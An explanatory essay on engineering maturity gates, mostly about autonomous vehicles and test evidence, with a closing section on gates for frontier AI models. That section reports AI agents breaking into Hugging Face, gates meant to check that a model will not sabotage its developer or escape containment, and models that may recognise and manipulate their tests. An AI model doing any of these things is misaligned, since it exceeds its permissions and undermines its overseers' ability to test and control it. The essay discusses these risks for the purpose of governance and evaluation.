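# Maturity gates in autonomous system projects: what must be verified before advancing, and who should judge

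## What a maturity gate is and what makes it hard

A maturity gate is a decision point between two stages of an engineering project. The project may enter the next stage only if certain evidence exists and somebody has examined it and approved the move. Space agencies and weapons buyers have used gates for decades. Builders of autonomous systems (machines, such as driverless cars, that act without a human at the controls) face the same kind of decision when they move a car from simulation to a test track, move it from the track to public streets, or remove the safety driver. People disagree about how strict these gates should be and who should judge them.

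A stage is a stretch of work with its own purpose. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) divides a typical project into four stages: technology development, product development, production and operation. Each stage has exit criteria, the conditions it must meet to count as complete. To move to the next stage, a team must produce documents such as test reports and data analyses before the organisation commits more resources.

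The readiness review is the meeting or process at which people examine this evidence. In its systems engineering rules, NASA (2023) calls what a team must demonstrate at a review "success criteria", and has the team write them into the review plan. For its space flight projects, NASA also separates the examination from the decision. An independent board conducts most of the major reviews together with the project manager, and both report to management. A named official, the Decision Authority, then decides whether and how the project continues, and signs a memorandum that sets its cost and schedule commitments. NASA introduced these "key decision points" after criticism from GAO and other outside reviewers. They were meant to "force a conscious decision", according to NASA Goddard's *7120.5D*, a summary of an earlier edition of the rules. Otherwise, a project can move into its next stage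 without anyone having decided that it should.

### Verification and validation

Verification is proof that a product meets its specification, and validation is proof that it does what its users need. People outside engineering often treat the two words as synonyms. NASA frames verification as the question "Did I build the product right" and validation as "Am I building the right product". Engineers can answer either question through tests, analysis, inspection or a demonstration.

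Suppose a specification requires a car to detect any object taller than one metre at a distance of 60 metres. The car does so in every trial, so it passes verification. Then it encounters a fallen cyclist lying in the road. The specification doesn't cover objects that low, so the car can satisfy it and still be unfit for the street. This is a bigger problem for autonomous systems than for most machines, because nobody can write down beforehand everything a street will contain. NASA partly addresses it by validating the requirements too. Engineers check that each one is clear, consistent with the others and possible to verify.

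### Technology readiness levels

The most common measure of maturity at gates is the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1 to 9. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974. It had seven levels, which were not formally defined until 1989, and NASA adopted the nine-level scale in the 1990s. For a 1999 report, GAO, the US government's auditor, asked managers at six commercial firms and in five weapon programmes to rate how mature their technologies were when they entered product development. It concluded that immature technologies made overruns and delays more likely. Heder (2017) traces the US Defense Department's requirement to use the scale to that investigation. The scale then spread to the European Union's research funding, where Heder expects confusion and abuse because it lacks guides fitted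 to each discipline.

In shortened form, these are the levels and the evidence that NASA now requires for each:

| TRL | What exists | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle, known from research | Peer-reviewed publications |
| 2 | A practical but speculative application | A written concept covering feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Analysis or experiments that confirm predictions of key parameters |
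| 4 | A rough working model in a laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions; a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | A medium-fidelity component in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions; a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 7 | A high-fidelity prototype in the operational environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
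| 8 | The final product, qualified by test and analysis | Test results that verify predictions |
| 9 | The final product in actual use | Records of operations |

Most rules depend on levels 6 and 7, and the evidence column is the same for both. The levels differ in where the test takes place and, for software, in how complete the tested software is. The operational environment is the place where the product will work. For a spacecraft, this is space. For a ground vehicle, it is whatever the scope of operations covers; for a driverless car, this is its operating domain, the roads, speeds and weather in which it is approved to drive. NASA defines a relevant environment as the subset of the operational environment needed to demonstrate the critical risks, one that stresses the particular advance in question.

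A relevant environment has to test the new technology against its critical risks, but it need not look realistic. If the new element in a delivery robot is a camera that finds pedestrians at night, an unlit track with moving dummies may well qualify, while a real car park, busy at noon, would not. At level 7, the team takes the prototype to the streets where it will work. By that point the software must have all its key functions and run well on the operational hardware, whereas partial integration is enough at level 6. Level 6 also leaves room for judgement, because somebody has to choose which risks are critical, and a team that chooses the easy ones will reach the level early.

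GAO wants a technology to reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before it enters product development. US law also uses the scale's vocabulary, making demonstration "in a relevant environment" one of the conditions for Milestone B, the gate at which a major weapon programme enters engineering and manufacturing development.

A level applies to one technology in one use. NASA gives the example of the space shuttle's fuel cell, which was at level 9. A major improvement to it would start again at level 1, while the original design would stay at 9. GAO similarly calls a technology critical if a system cannot meet its requirements without it and the technology is either new or used in a new way. A detector with years of service in a dry city may therefore need a new assessment before it is used in snow.

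### Safety cases

Even level 9 leaves open whether the whole machine is safe enough for the people around it. Engineers address that question with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It has three parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. For an imaginary shuttle bus, one small piece of a safety case might run:

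- Claim: by day, at up to 15 km/h, the shuttle stops in time for any pedestrian who steps into its path in the hospital car park.
- Argument: at that speed the shuttle needs 6 metres to stop, and it detects pedestrians at 20 metres or more.
- Evidence: braking tests with a full load, and 400 detection trials in the car park with the software release that will run there.

The claim here could be false even if the evidence is flawless. For example, a child who walks out from between two parked cars may be hidden from any detector until 3 metres away. Engineers call a specific doubt like this a defeater. Because the argument is written down, a reviewer can find the step that the doubt undermines, which is much harder with test reports alone.

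### Declared and verified status

Declared status is what a team says about how finished its work is. Verified status is readiness shown by evidence that someone other than its author can check. Take a team that reports, "Obstacle detection is done." Beside it, here is what an (invented) test record might hold:

| | Declared status | Verified status |
|---|---|---|
| What | "Obstacle detection" | Detection of adults, children and bicycles at 5 to 40 metres |
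| Version | Not stated | Software release 4.2 with the current camera |
| Conditions | Not stated | Closed track, daylight, dry; no runs at night or in rain |
| By whom | The team that wrote the software | A test group outside that team |
| Result | "Done" | 588 detections in 600 trials; all 12 misses were bicycles seen from behind |

Even in an honest team, people can mean different things by "done". A programmer may mean that the code exists and runs, while a manager takes it to mean that the car will detect a bicycle. The record shows which of them is right, and also what nobody knows yet, such as how the detector behaves in rain. It goes out of date once the team ships release 4.3, because the 600 trials tested software that is no longer in the car.

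OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs security chips, gives every block of the chip separate design and verification stages, numbered D0 to D3 and V0 to V3. D2 means that the designers have implemented every feature, and D3 means that they have also added the security countermeasures and fixed the bugs. At V1, a test plan exists and testing is under way. To reach V2, every planned test must pass, and the tests must exercise 90% of the code and 90% of the functions on the coverage plan. V3 requires 100% for both, apart from gaps that reviewers have waived.

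The design and verification labels often differ. In the status table of OpenTitan's *Hardware*, the block lc_ctrl is at D3 and V1, which means its design is complete but much of its testing remains. The block rram_ctrl is at D2 and V0, with all its features in place but no working test setup. A single "progress" label would hide these differences. Labels also vary by version. Version 1.0.0 of the block gpio has final sign-off at D3 and V3, while version 2.0.0 is back at D1 and V1. The entry for i2c carries a note that its verification label broadly excludes features for working with several controllers at once.

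A block's design label can reasonably be ahead of its verification label, since engineers have to build a thing before they can test all of it. lowRISC's *Releases*, the project's release log, records a pre-production milestone at which every block had been signed off at D2 and V1 or better, with verification to be completed in the next phase. The labels come from within the project. Maintainers nominate their own blocks for the next stage in a public request that other reviewers can challenge. Final sign-off is stricter because it goes to a Technical Committee and the entry must identify the exact version of the code.

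### What makes a gate hard

A hard gate prevents the next stage from starting until the gate's conditions are met. Many gates in project plans don't stop anything. A gate is hard when the organisation sets the criteria beforehand, others can check the evidence, the decision-maker is free to refuse, and a refusal halts funding or work.

Criteria must come before results because a team that has seen its results can usually find a standard they meet. The readiness scale provides some protection against this. The evidence for levels 4 to 8 is a comparison of test results with predictions, so somebody must have written a prediction down. NASA's 2023 rules now also require projects to settle their verification and validation plan by the preliminary design review. The previous edition required verification and validation results but set no date for the plan.

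Evidence is checkable when an outsider can repeat the tests, and a longer report or a green box on a slide isn't enough for that. OpenTitan requires the exact code version to be named at sign-off, which lets an outsider rebuild the design as it stood that day and run the tests again.

A reviewer's freedom to refuse to let a project advance depends on who funds the reviewer and whom the reviewer reports to. NASA funds its Technical Authorities, the officials responsible for engineering, safety and health, separately from the projects they oversee, and its review boards work under conflict-of-interest rules. The person who makes the final decision is still fairly close to the project. The agency's Associate Administrator decides on projects that cost more than $2 billion or carry astronauts, but for most smaller ones the NASA Decision Authority is the head of the directorate that runs the programme,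 who can refuse but also has reasons to want the mission to fly. Companies can have even less separation between reviewer and project. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reviews its own software releases.

The last property is the easiest to lose. At NASA, the next phase and its cost and schedule commitments begin with the Decision Authority's approval. But if a developer has already hired the staff and committed to a launch city before the reviewers meet, a verdict of "not ready" changes very little.

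### Pass, waiver, fail

A gate can end in a pass, a pass with a waiver, or a failure. Failure can lead to cancellation, but it does not have to. When a technology is too immature to proceed, GAO advises the manager to switch to a mature alternative, discuss changing the requirements with the user, or keep developing the technology. Changing the requirements deserves some suspicion because a team can also use it to make the gate easier to pass, but it is legitimate if the user openly agrees to, for example, a slower vehicle.

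A waiver is formal permission to pass a gate with a condition unmet. NASA defines it as a documented authorisation. A waiver differs from ignoring the rule because the document records which condition is missing and who accepted its absence. Waivers are ordinary, and NASA's rules describe some tailoring of requirements to the project as "necessary and expected".

Milestone B shows how much such details matter. Before late 2024, a weapon programme could not pass until the responsible official certified that its technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment, according to the text at FindLaw. The official could waive this for critical national security objectives, but every later budget document then had to state "prominently and clearly" that the programme had not met the requirements, until it did. In December 2024 Congress replaced the words "certification required before" in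 the section's title with "factors to be considered before", according to the U.S. Code. Under the text in PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, the official must now confirm that they considered whether the technology had been demonstrated, among other factors, and must send Congress a written record within 15 days of approval. The U.S. Code still requires an independent technical risk assessment before the decision, but Congress repealed the waiver clause and the budget notice together. On a plain reading, an official can now consider the lack of a demonstration and still approve the programme without a waiver.

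## What must be verified before each stage of an autonomous system project

The checks required at each gate should depend on who could get hurt in the next stage. Suppose an electric van is meant to deliver groceries in one suburb, by day, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 25 mph. It endangers nobody while it is only a design, but it can injure the engineers who test it on a closed track, and on a street it can injure members of the public, including children, who know nothing about the project.

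The van has to pass five gates, which roughly follow the sequence Waymo (2020) describes for its own cars, from simulation and closed courses to public roads with a trained driver, then to a small driverless service that grows gradually. The last column of the table lists what a team may offer instead of the evidence, often in good faith.

| Gate | Claim | Evidence | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
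| Design to prototype | The design has a safeguard against every serious hazard the team can find | A hazard analysis that links each hazard to a requirement and a planned test | A demonstration vehicle that drives round a car park |
| Simulation to closed track | The software copes with the suburb's traffic in simulation, and staff can stop the van if it misbehaves | Results against pass marks set beforehand; written predictions for the track; a working emergency stop | A total of simulated miles |
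| Closed track to public road with a safety driver | The van and its safety driver are together safe enough for the street | Track results that match the predictions; takeover tests with the drivers who will do the job | A smooth run on a rehearsed route |
| Removal of the driver | The van is safe enough with nobody aboard to rescue it | Road miles on the current version, with a simulation of every takeover; fallback tests | A total of miles without a crash |
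| Growth of the fleet | The risk stays acceptable with more vans, and the staff can cope with them | Measured rates from the small fleet; incident drills at the planned size | A completed launch task list |

### From the drawing board to the fleet

Before anyone builds the van, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways it could hurt someone. Some hazards come from broken parts. Waymo specifies duplicate actuators, the devices that move the brakes and steering, because a driverless car has no driver to compensate when one fails. Other hazards arise when nothing has broken, and Waymo looks for these with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that examines how components interact.

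Requirements also follow from the operating domain. If the van takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in about 18 metres from 25 mph but needs about 51 metres from 45 mph. Sensors that suit the suburb may have too short a range for a main road, and the team can work that out before it buys any. A demonstration in a car park won't reveal this problem and is unlikely to reveal a brake failure.

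Simulation can test the software in thousands of situations that would be slow or dangerous to stage physically. Waymo takes its scenarios from road logs, track runs, crash databases and studies of ordinary driving, and includes many in which another road user is about to cause a collision. The choice of scenarios matters much more than the mileage, because even a million simulated miles don't show how the software responds to a child running into the road unless that happens in the simulation.

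The simulator may also be wrong, and the team needs track tests to find out. In Waymo's example, engineers brake a real car hard on a closed course and check that the simulated car behaves the same way with the same braking profile. The van's team should write down what the simulator predicts for each track test before running the test. The team doesn't have to prove the simulator right at this gate, since only staff and dummies will be on the track, but it needs a working stop button.

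Before moving from the track to the street, the team needs proof that the simulator matches the van's behaviour on the track. If the simulator predicted a stop in 18 metres and the van took 24, every near miss in simulation is in doubt. The team also has to test the safety driver, who becomes part of the system. Suppose the van drifts towards a parked car and is 1.5 seconds from hitting it. A fresh driver might notice and steer away in one second, but after three dull hours the same driver might take two, which is too late. Waymo runs a fatigue management programme for its drivers. A smooth demonstration on a rehearsed route tests neither the simulator nor the driver's reactions.

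Removing the driver requires the most detailed examination. Suppose the van has covered 50,000 miles in the suburb without a crash, but its drivers took over 40 times. The drivers may have prevented crashes that the van would have had alone. Waymo addresses this problem with counterfactual simulation, in which engineers take each intervention and simulate what the car would have done without it. For the van, the result might be 37 harmless outcomes, two scraped bumpers and one cyclist struck at 20 mph. The simulated collision with the cyclist counts against the van even though the real cyclist was unharmed.

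The method relies on assumptions about how other people would react. The simulated cyclist might have swerved or braked, and Waymo has to model such reactions from data on human behaviour. It acknowledges that these models are fairly uncertain, more so for pedestrians and cyclists than for drivers. Waymo also uses simulation for scale and real driving for credibility, and considers neither sufficient alone.

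The team then needs a standard for judging the predicted crashes. Waymo considers an ordinary driving test too low a bar, since it covers only basic skills in normal traffic, and it doesn't accept a comparison with drunk or distracted drivers either. Its benchmark is an ordinarily safe human driver, though it concedes that crash data are hard to match to a particular operating domain. The standard allows for some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, so long as it isn't unreasonable. Waymo also measures how often its cars break traffic rules or fail to finish a trip. A van that freezes in the middle of a junction hasn't hit anyone, but it may be holding up an ambulance. (Waymo has since set out twelve criteria for approving a release.)

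A larger fleet needs more help from staff even if the van stays the same. Say each van drives 100 miles a day and needs help once per 10,000 miles. Ten vans will need help once every ten days, while a thousand will need it ten times a day, and several may need it at once during a thunderstorm. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which sets out Waymo's approach to safety cases, therefore treats the scale of deployment as part of what a readiness review approves, along with the vehicle, its domain and how the company operates it. Waymo's reviewers also assess field operations, monitoring and the ability to respond to events as they happen, and a missed target delays approval. A launch task list may show that the permits, depots and chargers are ready, but not whether three operators can handle eight stranded vans.

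### What every gate requires

**Hazards need a trail to tested requirements.** NASA requires crewed spacecraft to perform the functions that keep the crew alive without help from Earth. NASA's *HR-39*, the page of its software handbook on that requirement, includes a simple measure of progress: the percentage of hazards that engineers have traced to both software requirements and test procedures. For the van, one complete trace might run:

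- Hazard: the van pulls away while a customer is still reaching into the hold.
- Requirement: the van stays still while the door is open or a person is within one metre of it.
- Test: 200 attempts to make it pull away, using adult and child dummies, some with a jammed door sensor.
- Result: the van stayed still in 197. All three failures involved the jammed sensor.

The team needs the last line to know whether the van follows the rule and what to repair. Even a full set of traces can't cover a hazard nobody thought of, and Waymo counts discovering unknown risks among the main benefits of driving on real roads.

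NASA asks for "objective evidence", which it defines as unbiased, documented facts showing that assurance staff performed or confirmed an activity. Its examples range from staff signatures on tests they witnessed to a dated email stating that they confirmed something. The email is decent evidence that somebody checked, but a reader needs the test record to know what the test found.

**Evidence lapses after a change** because it applies to only one version of the van in one operating domain. Waymo makes a new readiness decision for every software upgrade, major hardware change, new operating mode or significant expansion of the domain. A car that is ready for residential streets with a 25 mph limit may need a different analysis for streets with mixed speeds. NASA similarly calls for a safety review of every software change and every defect.

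Suppose the van's learned detector misses bicycles seen from behind, and the team retrains it until it finds them. Retraining can alter the detector's behaviour everywhere, so it may now miss wheelchairs that it found last month. A change of season can also cause new misses, even if the software stays the same. The team learns little from trials in June about how the detector will cope with low sun and wet leaves in November.

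Some earlier evidence remains valid after a software change. A new detector doesn't change the brakes, so the braking tests still count if somebody checks that the new software doesn't delay the command to brake. The team has to make that argument for each old result it wants to keep. It can also replace some of the lost evidence by running the new software against recordings of past drives. Waymo does this, and it is fast enough for individual developers to do themselves. However, the people in the recordings were reacting to the old software, so engineers have to simulate how they would have reacted to the new one.

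**A van built from mature parts can still be immature.** If the van needs ten parts, and each works on 99.9% of trips independently of the others, all ten work on only about 99% of trips, so the van fails about ten times as often as any single part. Parts can also conflict even when each meets its specification. Suppose the detector is allowed up to 0.4 seconds to report a pedestrian and always meets that limit, while the planning software passes tests written for a delay of 0.2 seconds. The van can then brake 0.2 seconds late, and at 25 mph it travels more than two metres in that time. Neither team has a failed test to investigate, and the parts' readiness levels don't cover the combination.

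**The fallback and the incident response need their own tests.** The fallback is what a vehicle does when it can't continue normally, and ordinary driving seldom triggers it. If a Waymo car fails completely, low-level computers apply the brakes. After a milder fault, the car drives itself somewhere more suitable, such as a side street. The van's team should deliberately cause such failures by cutting power to the main computer at full speed, covering a camera, and dropping the radio link halfway through a turn. The link needs testing because Waymo's remote staff can advise a car but can't steer it, and the car must not depend on them for anything urgent. NASA goes further and requires spacecraft to be able to make themselves safe even when the crew is incapacitated.

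Control room staff need practice as well, because a written procedure, though useful, doesn't show that they can follow it when they are busy. Waymo coordinates with police and emergency crews, and keeps engineers on call day and night who can take all or part of the fleet off the road. For the van, a drill might begin with a staged call from a firefighter whose hose it is blocking. The team would then measure how long the staff take to answer, to move the van and, if the fault could affect other vans, to stop the rest of the fleet.

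### How many clean miles are enough

A mileage total becomes proper evidence when the team works out beforehand how many miles it needs. If every mile has the same chance *r* of a failure, and failures are independent, then the chance of *n* failure-free miles in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is small, this is very nearly e^(−*rn*).

Now let *r* be the failure rate that the team wants to exclude. If the van were really that bad, a long clean run would be unlikely. The team plans enough miles to bring the chance of such a run down to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence it wants:

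e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of the test:

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per 10,000 miles takes about 30,000 miles without a failure, because the required distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, times the 10,000 miles. Ten vans driving 100 miles a day each can cover that in a month. Showing that the system causes less than one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death.

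If the team thinks one failure may occur, it needs a longer test. The chance of at most one failure is e^(−*rn*) × (1 + *rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 4.7. The factor therefore rises from 3.0 to 4.7, and the test from 30,000 miles to about 47,000. For two failures the factor is 6.3. The team has to choose how many failures to permit before it starts. If it plans for none, has one, and then extends the test to 47,000 miles, the chance of passing a van that fails once per 10,000 miles rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

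Resetting the counter after every failure is worse, because a team that keeps restarting will eventually get a clean run. A van that fails once per 10,000 miles has a 5% chance of completing any given 30,000 miles without a failure. Restarting after a repair is legitimate, since the earlier miles were driven on an old version, but a team that has repaired and restarted fifteen times should tell the reviewers about all fifteen restarts.

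Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly more than the round figure above, so they arrived at 275 million clean miles instead of 300 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years for that. They then asked harder questions, because a real fleet will have failures. Their results, all at 95% confidence, were:

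| What the miles must demonstrate | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

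The test in the last row also has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For deaths, this test would take the fleet of 100 cars about 500 years. Smaller improvements are even harder to demonstrate, because the required distance is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two rates. Showing that cars are 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. For injuries and crashes, the test in the first row would take only a few million miles, but the cars must have none over that distance.

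A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner. Three thousand vans, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would reach 300 million miles in twelve months. But the team would have to put all 3,000 driverless vans on the streets before knowing whether they were safe. It would also have to leave the software unchanged for the whole year, even after finding a fault, or argue that the miles driven on older versions still count.

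Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, added that the test fleet must meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. If the vans only go out on dry mornings after the school run, 300 million miles won't rule out a high death rate at four o'clock in the rain. The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

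Test mileage is useful for ruling out frequent failures. By September 2020 Waymo had driven 74,000 miles with no human driver. Even if nothing had failed over that distance, Waymo could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failures more frequent than about one per 25,000 miles, so its case for safety had to rest mostly on other evidence. Favarò and colleagues accept that it will take years to gain high confidence from observed outcomes.

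Tests of specific dangerous situations can close some of the gap. Suppose a child runs out in front of the van once per 100,000 miles. If the team stages 1,000 such events on the track and the van avoids the dummy every time, the same formula gives an upper limit of 3 failures per 1,000 events. Multiplying the two rates gives at most 3 such collisions per 100 million miles. Establishing that limit through road driving alone would take about 100 million miles without such a collision.

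The saving depends on children running out about as often as the team thinks, and in much the same way as the dummies. Either assumption may be wrong. The saving also covers only this one danger. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, scenario tests and pilot projects for much the same reason, but they expect uncertainty to remain when cars go on sale.

### The matching gates for a frontier AI model

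Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have no equivalent of the closed track used to test self-driving cars. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides their progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The move to internal deployment deserves a serious gate because a model that writes code and runs commands on its developer's own computers can do damage before any customer has access to it.

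| Gate | Claim | Evidence | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | The model will not sabotage its developer's work or break out of the systems that contain it | Tests of its abilities and of whether it behaves as intended; attacks on the isolation around it | The previous model caused no trouble |
| Before release | Outsiders can't use the model to cause severe harm, even if they try to get round its safeguards | Tests of dangerous abilities; attempts by internal and external testers to defeat the safeguards | A list of installed safeguards |

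Developers use capability thresholds to decide how much evidence they need. Higher levels on NASA's readiness scale are desirable, but a capability threshold marks a level of dangerous ability, and a model that reaches it needs stronger protection before it can advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards during development too. OpenAI (2026) has since added a Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to Californian and European law, but it kept the older document as the foundation.

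OpenAI first classed a model as Critical in 2026. In early August, after testing a forthcoming model named Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened its controls without waiting for proof. By 1 September it had evidence that Astra had this ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

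This gate temporarily halted work at OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, then restarted that run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. For Astra and similar models, it also introduced an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, that must be completed before internal use. The two-week pause came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company tightened the gate in response to a break-in that its earlier controls had not prevented.

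Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets four thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers help for people with basic technical training, and the other covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. The third threshold applies to models that could carry out serious sabotage inside organisations that rely on them. The fourth concerns automated research, and a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is a plausible cause.

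Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level at these thresholds, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, says that honesty about such limits is better than commitments nobody will keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

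Anthropic's published rules are also stricter about release than about internal use. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a risk analysis. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish one after concluding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, so staff may be using the model before the analysis appears. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must approve relevant development and deployment decisions, but outsiders may see the reasoning only afterwards.

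### When the tests become too easy

Many capability tests are used to rule out dangerous abilities. If a model can't complete a task that is easier than the dangerous work, the developer can reasonably conclude that it can't do the dangerous work either. This reasoning no longer applies once the model completes the task. For example, four successive models might score 9, 16, 20 and 20 on a test with 20 research tasks. The last two may differ as much as the first two, but the test can't measure the difference because both have the maximum score. A perfect score also doesn't prove that either model can do the dangerous work, since the test tasks are easier.

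In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like", one of which was a survey of its own staff. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although it had concluded that its policy did not yet require one. If a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability, the cautious response is to act as though the model has it. OpenAI's decision on Astra followed similar logic.

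Even a low score can mislead, because a model's score, unlike a van's braking distance, depends on how hard the testers try to get a good performance. In 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. More recently, Anthropic has warned in its current policy that models may increasingly be able to recognise and manipulate tests.

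Developers can write harder tests, which will help until models pass those too. For now, Anthropic says it can't specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, which is close to asking for a safety case. An argument can include evidence that no single test provides. But nobody can set an exact pass mark for an argument beforehand, and having one was part of what made a gate firm. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

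## The view that only demonstrated maturity should open a gate

On the strictest view of gates, a project should not commit to building a product until tests have shown that its critical technologies work. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) makes this case at length, mostly on financial grounds. Any new technology will surprise its developers. A surprise costs little while a few people are working in a laboratory, but a lot once a company has hired hundreds of people to build a product around the technology.

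Suppose the grocery van needs a new radar that works in heavy rain, and the radar has a fault that takes six months to fix. If only the eight engineers developing the radar are held up, the delay takes up four person-years. If the company has 80 people working on the van who all have to wait, it takes up 40. GAO cites industry experts who estimate a similar tenfold saving from solving problems before product development starts, but it doesn't name them or explain how they got the figure. The real multiple must vary a great deal, since it depends on how many people are waiting and whether they can do something useful in the meantime. For a large hardware project, though, it is hard to see how finding the fault late could take less labor.

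People also react differently to failure after a commitment. Laboratory staff expect some tests to fail, but in a programme with a budget and a delivery date, the same failure draws criticism. At the Pentagon in 1999, a manager who asked for another year to mature a technology could lose the funding for the next phase. GAO therefore wanted science organisations to mature technologies first, and product managers to have the authority to refuse any that weren't ready. But weapon programmes had far more money than science projects, so the easiest way to pay for an immature technology was often to put it into a weapon. The Air Force did this in 1996 with its Airborne Laser, whose two key technologies were at levels 3 and 4.

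The position allows some flexibility. GAO reports that officials who use the readiness scale sometimes accept a lower level, for example when the schedule leaves plenty of time for the technology to mature. They may also demand a higher level if the whole product depends on the technology.

### What the 1999 study found

GAO examined 23 technologies, of which 19 came from five weapon programmes. The other four came from the car maker Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. Managers rated them at anywhere from level 2 to level 9 at the time they entered a product. Programmes whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at launch had met their targets for cost, schedule and performance, or were on course to meet them. Programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below suffered large overruns. For four products, GAO gives the results in figures:

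| Product | Levels of its key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant antiarmor submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The antiarmor submunition was a self-guiding weapon that would find moving tanks by the sound they made. When the Army launched the programme, the listening sensor existed only in paper studies, which put it at level 2. The idea came from a contractor in 1985 and went straight into a weapon programme with little or no review by the Army's own scientists. More than six years passed before the Army built a prototype of the sensor. Programme officials attributed the overruns at least partly to unknowns about the new technologies.

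At Ford, scientists and the team designing a vehicle signed an agreement on the performance, cost, quality and weight that a new technology had to achieve. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, met its targets and went into the Jaguar. A night vision system had reached level 8 but missed its targets because it cost too much, and the Jaguar team turned it down. GAO uses this as an example of managers with the power to say no, but the managers rejected the system because of its cost, not because it was immature.

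The Marine Corps offers a better example of refusing to advance a programme because its technology was immature. It wanted an amphibious vehicle that could travel at 20 to 25 knots in the open ocean, which required a fairly compact engine producing 2,700 horsepower. The Office of Naval Research advised that the propulsion technology wasn't ready, and the Marine Corps and Navy delayed the programme from 1991 to 1995, until a near-prototype engine delivered the power. By contrast, when the Comanche's programme manager feared that the sensors and electronics would be late and asked for easier requirements, the officials who set the requirements thought him too cautious and told GAO that they "would not take no for an answer".

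### How much the study proves

GAO chose six companies because they were known for developing advanced products quickly, and it chose weapon programmes to include some with problems and some without. This is a reasonable way to learn how good projects work, but it can't show how often immature technology leads to an overrun. Estimating that would also require data on programmes that started with immature technology and didn't overrun, and on those that waited for the technology to mature and overran anyway.

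The sample is also tiny, with measured outcomes for only four products. The two with the least mature technologies were the two that overran, but that would happen by chance one time in six even if readiness had no connection with overruns. Three of the five weapon programmes aren't in the table because they hadn't been in development long enough to have results. One of these, the Marine Corps vehicle, was within 15% of its estimates in 1999, but most of its difficult work was still to come.

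The ratings are also less reliable because the managers gave them in retrospect, often years after the launch. A manager whose sensor had caused a decade of trouble would probably remember it as immature, and might prefer that explanation to bad management. Ratings recorded at the time would be much stronger evidence.

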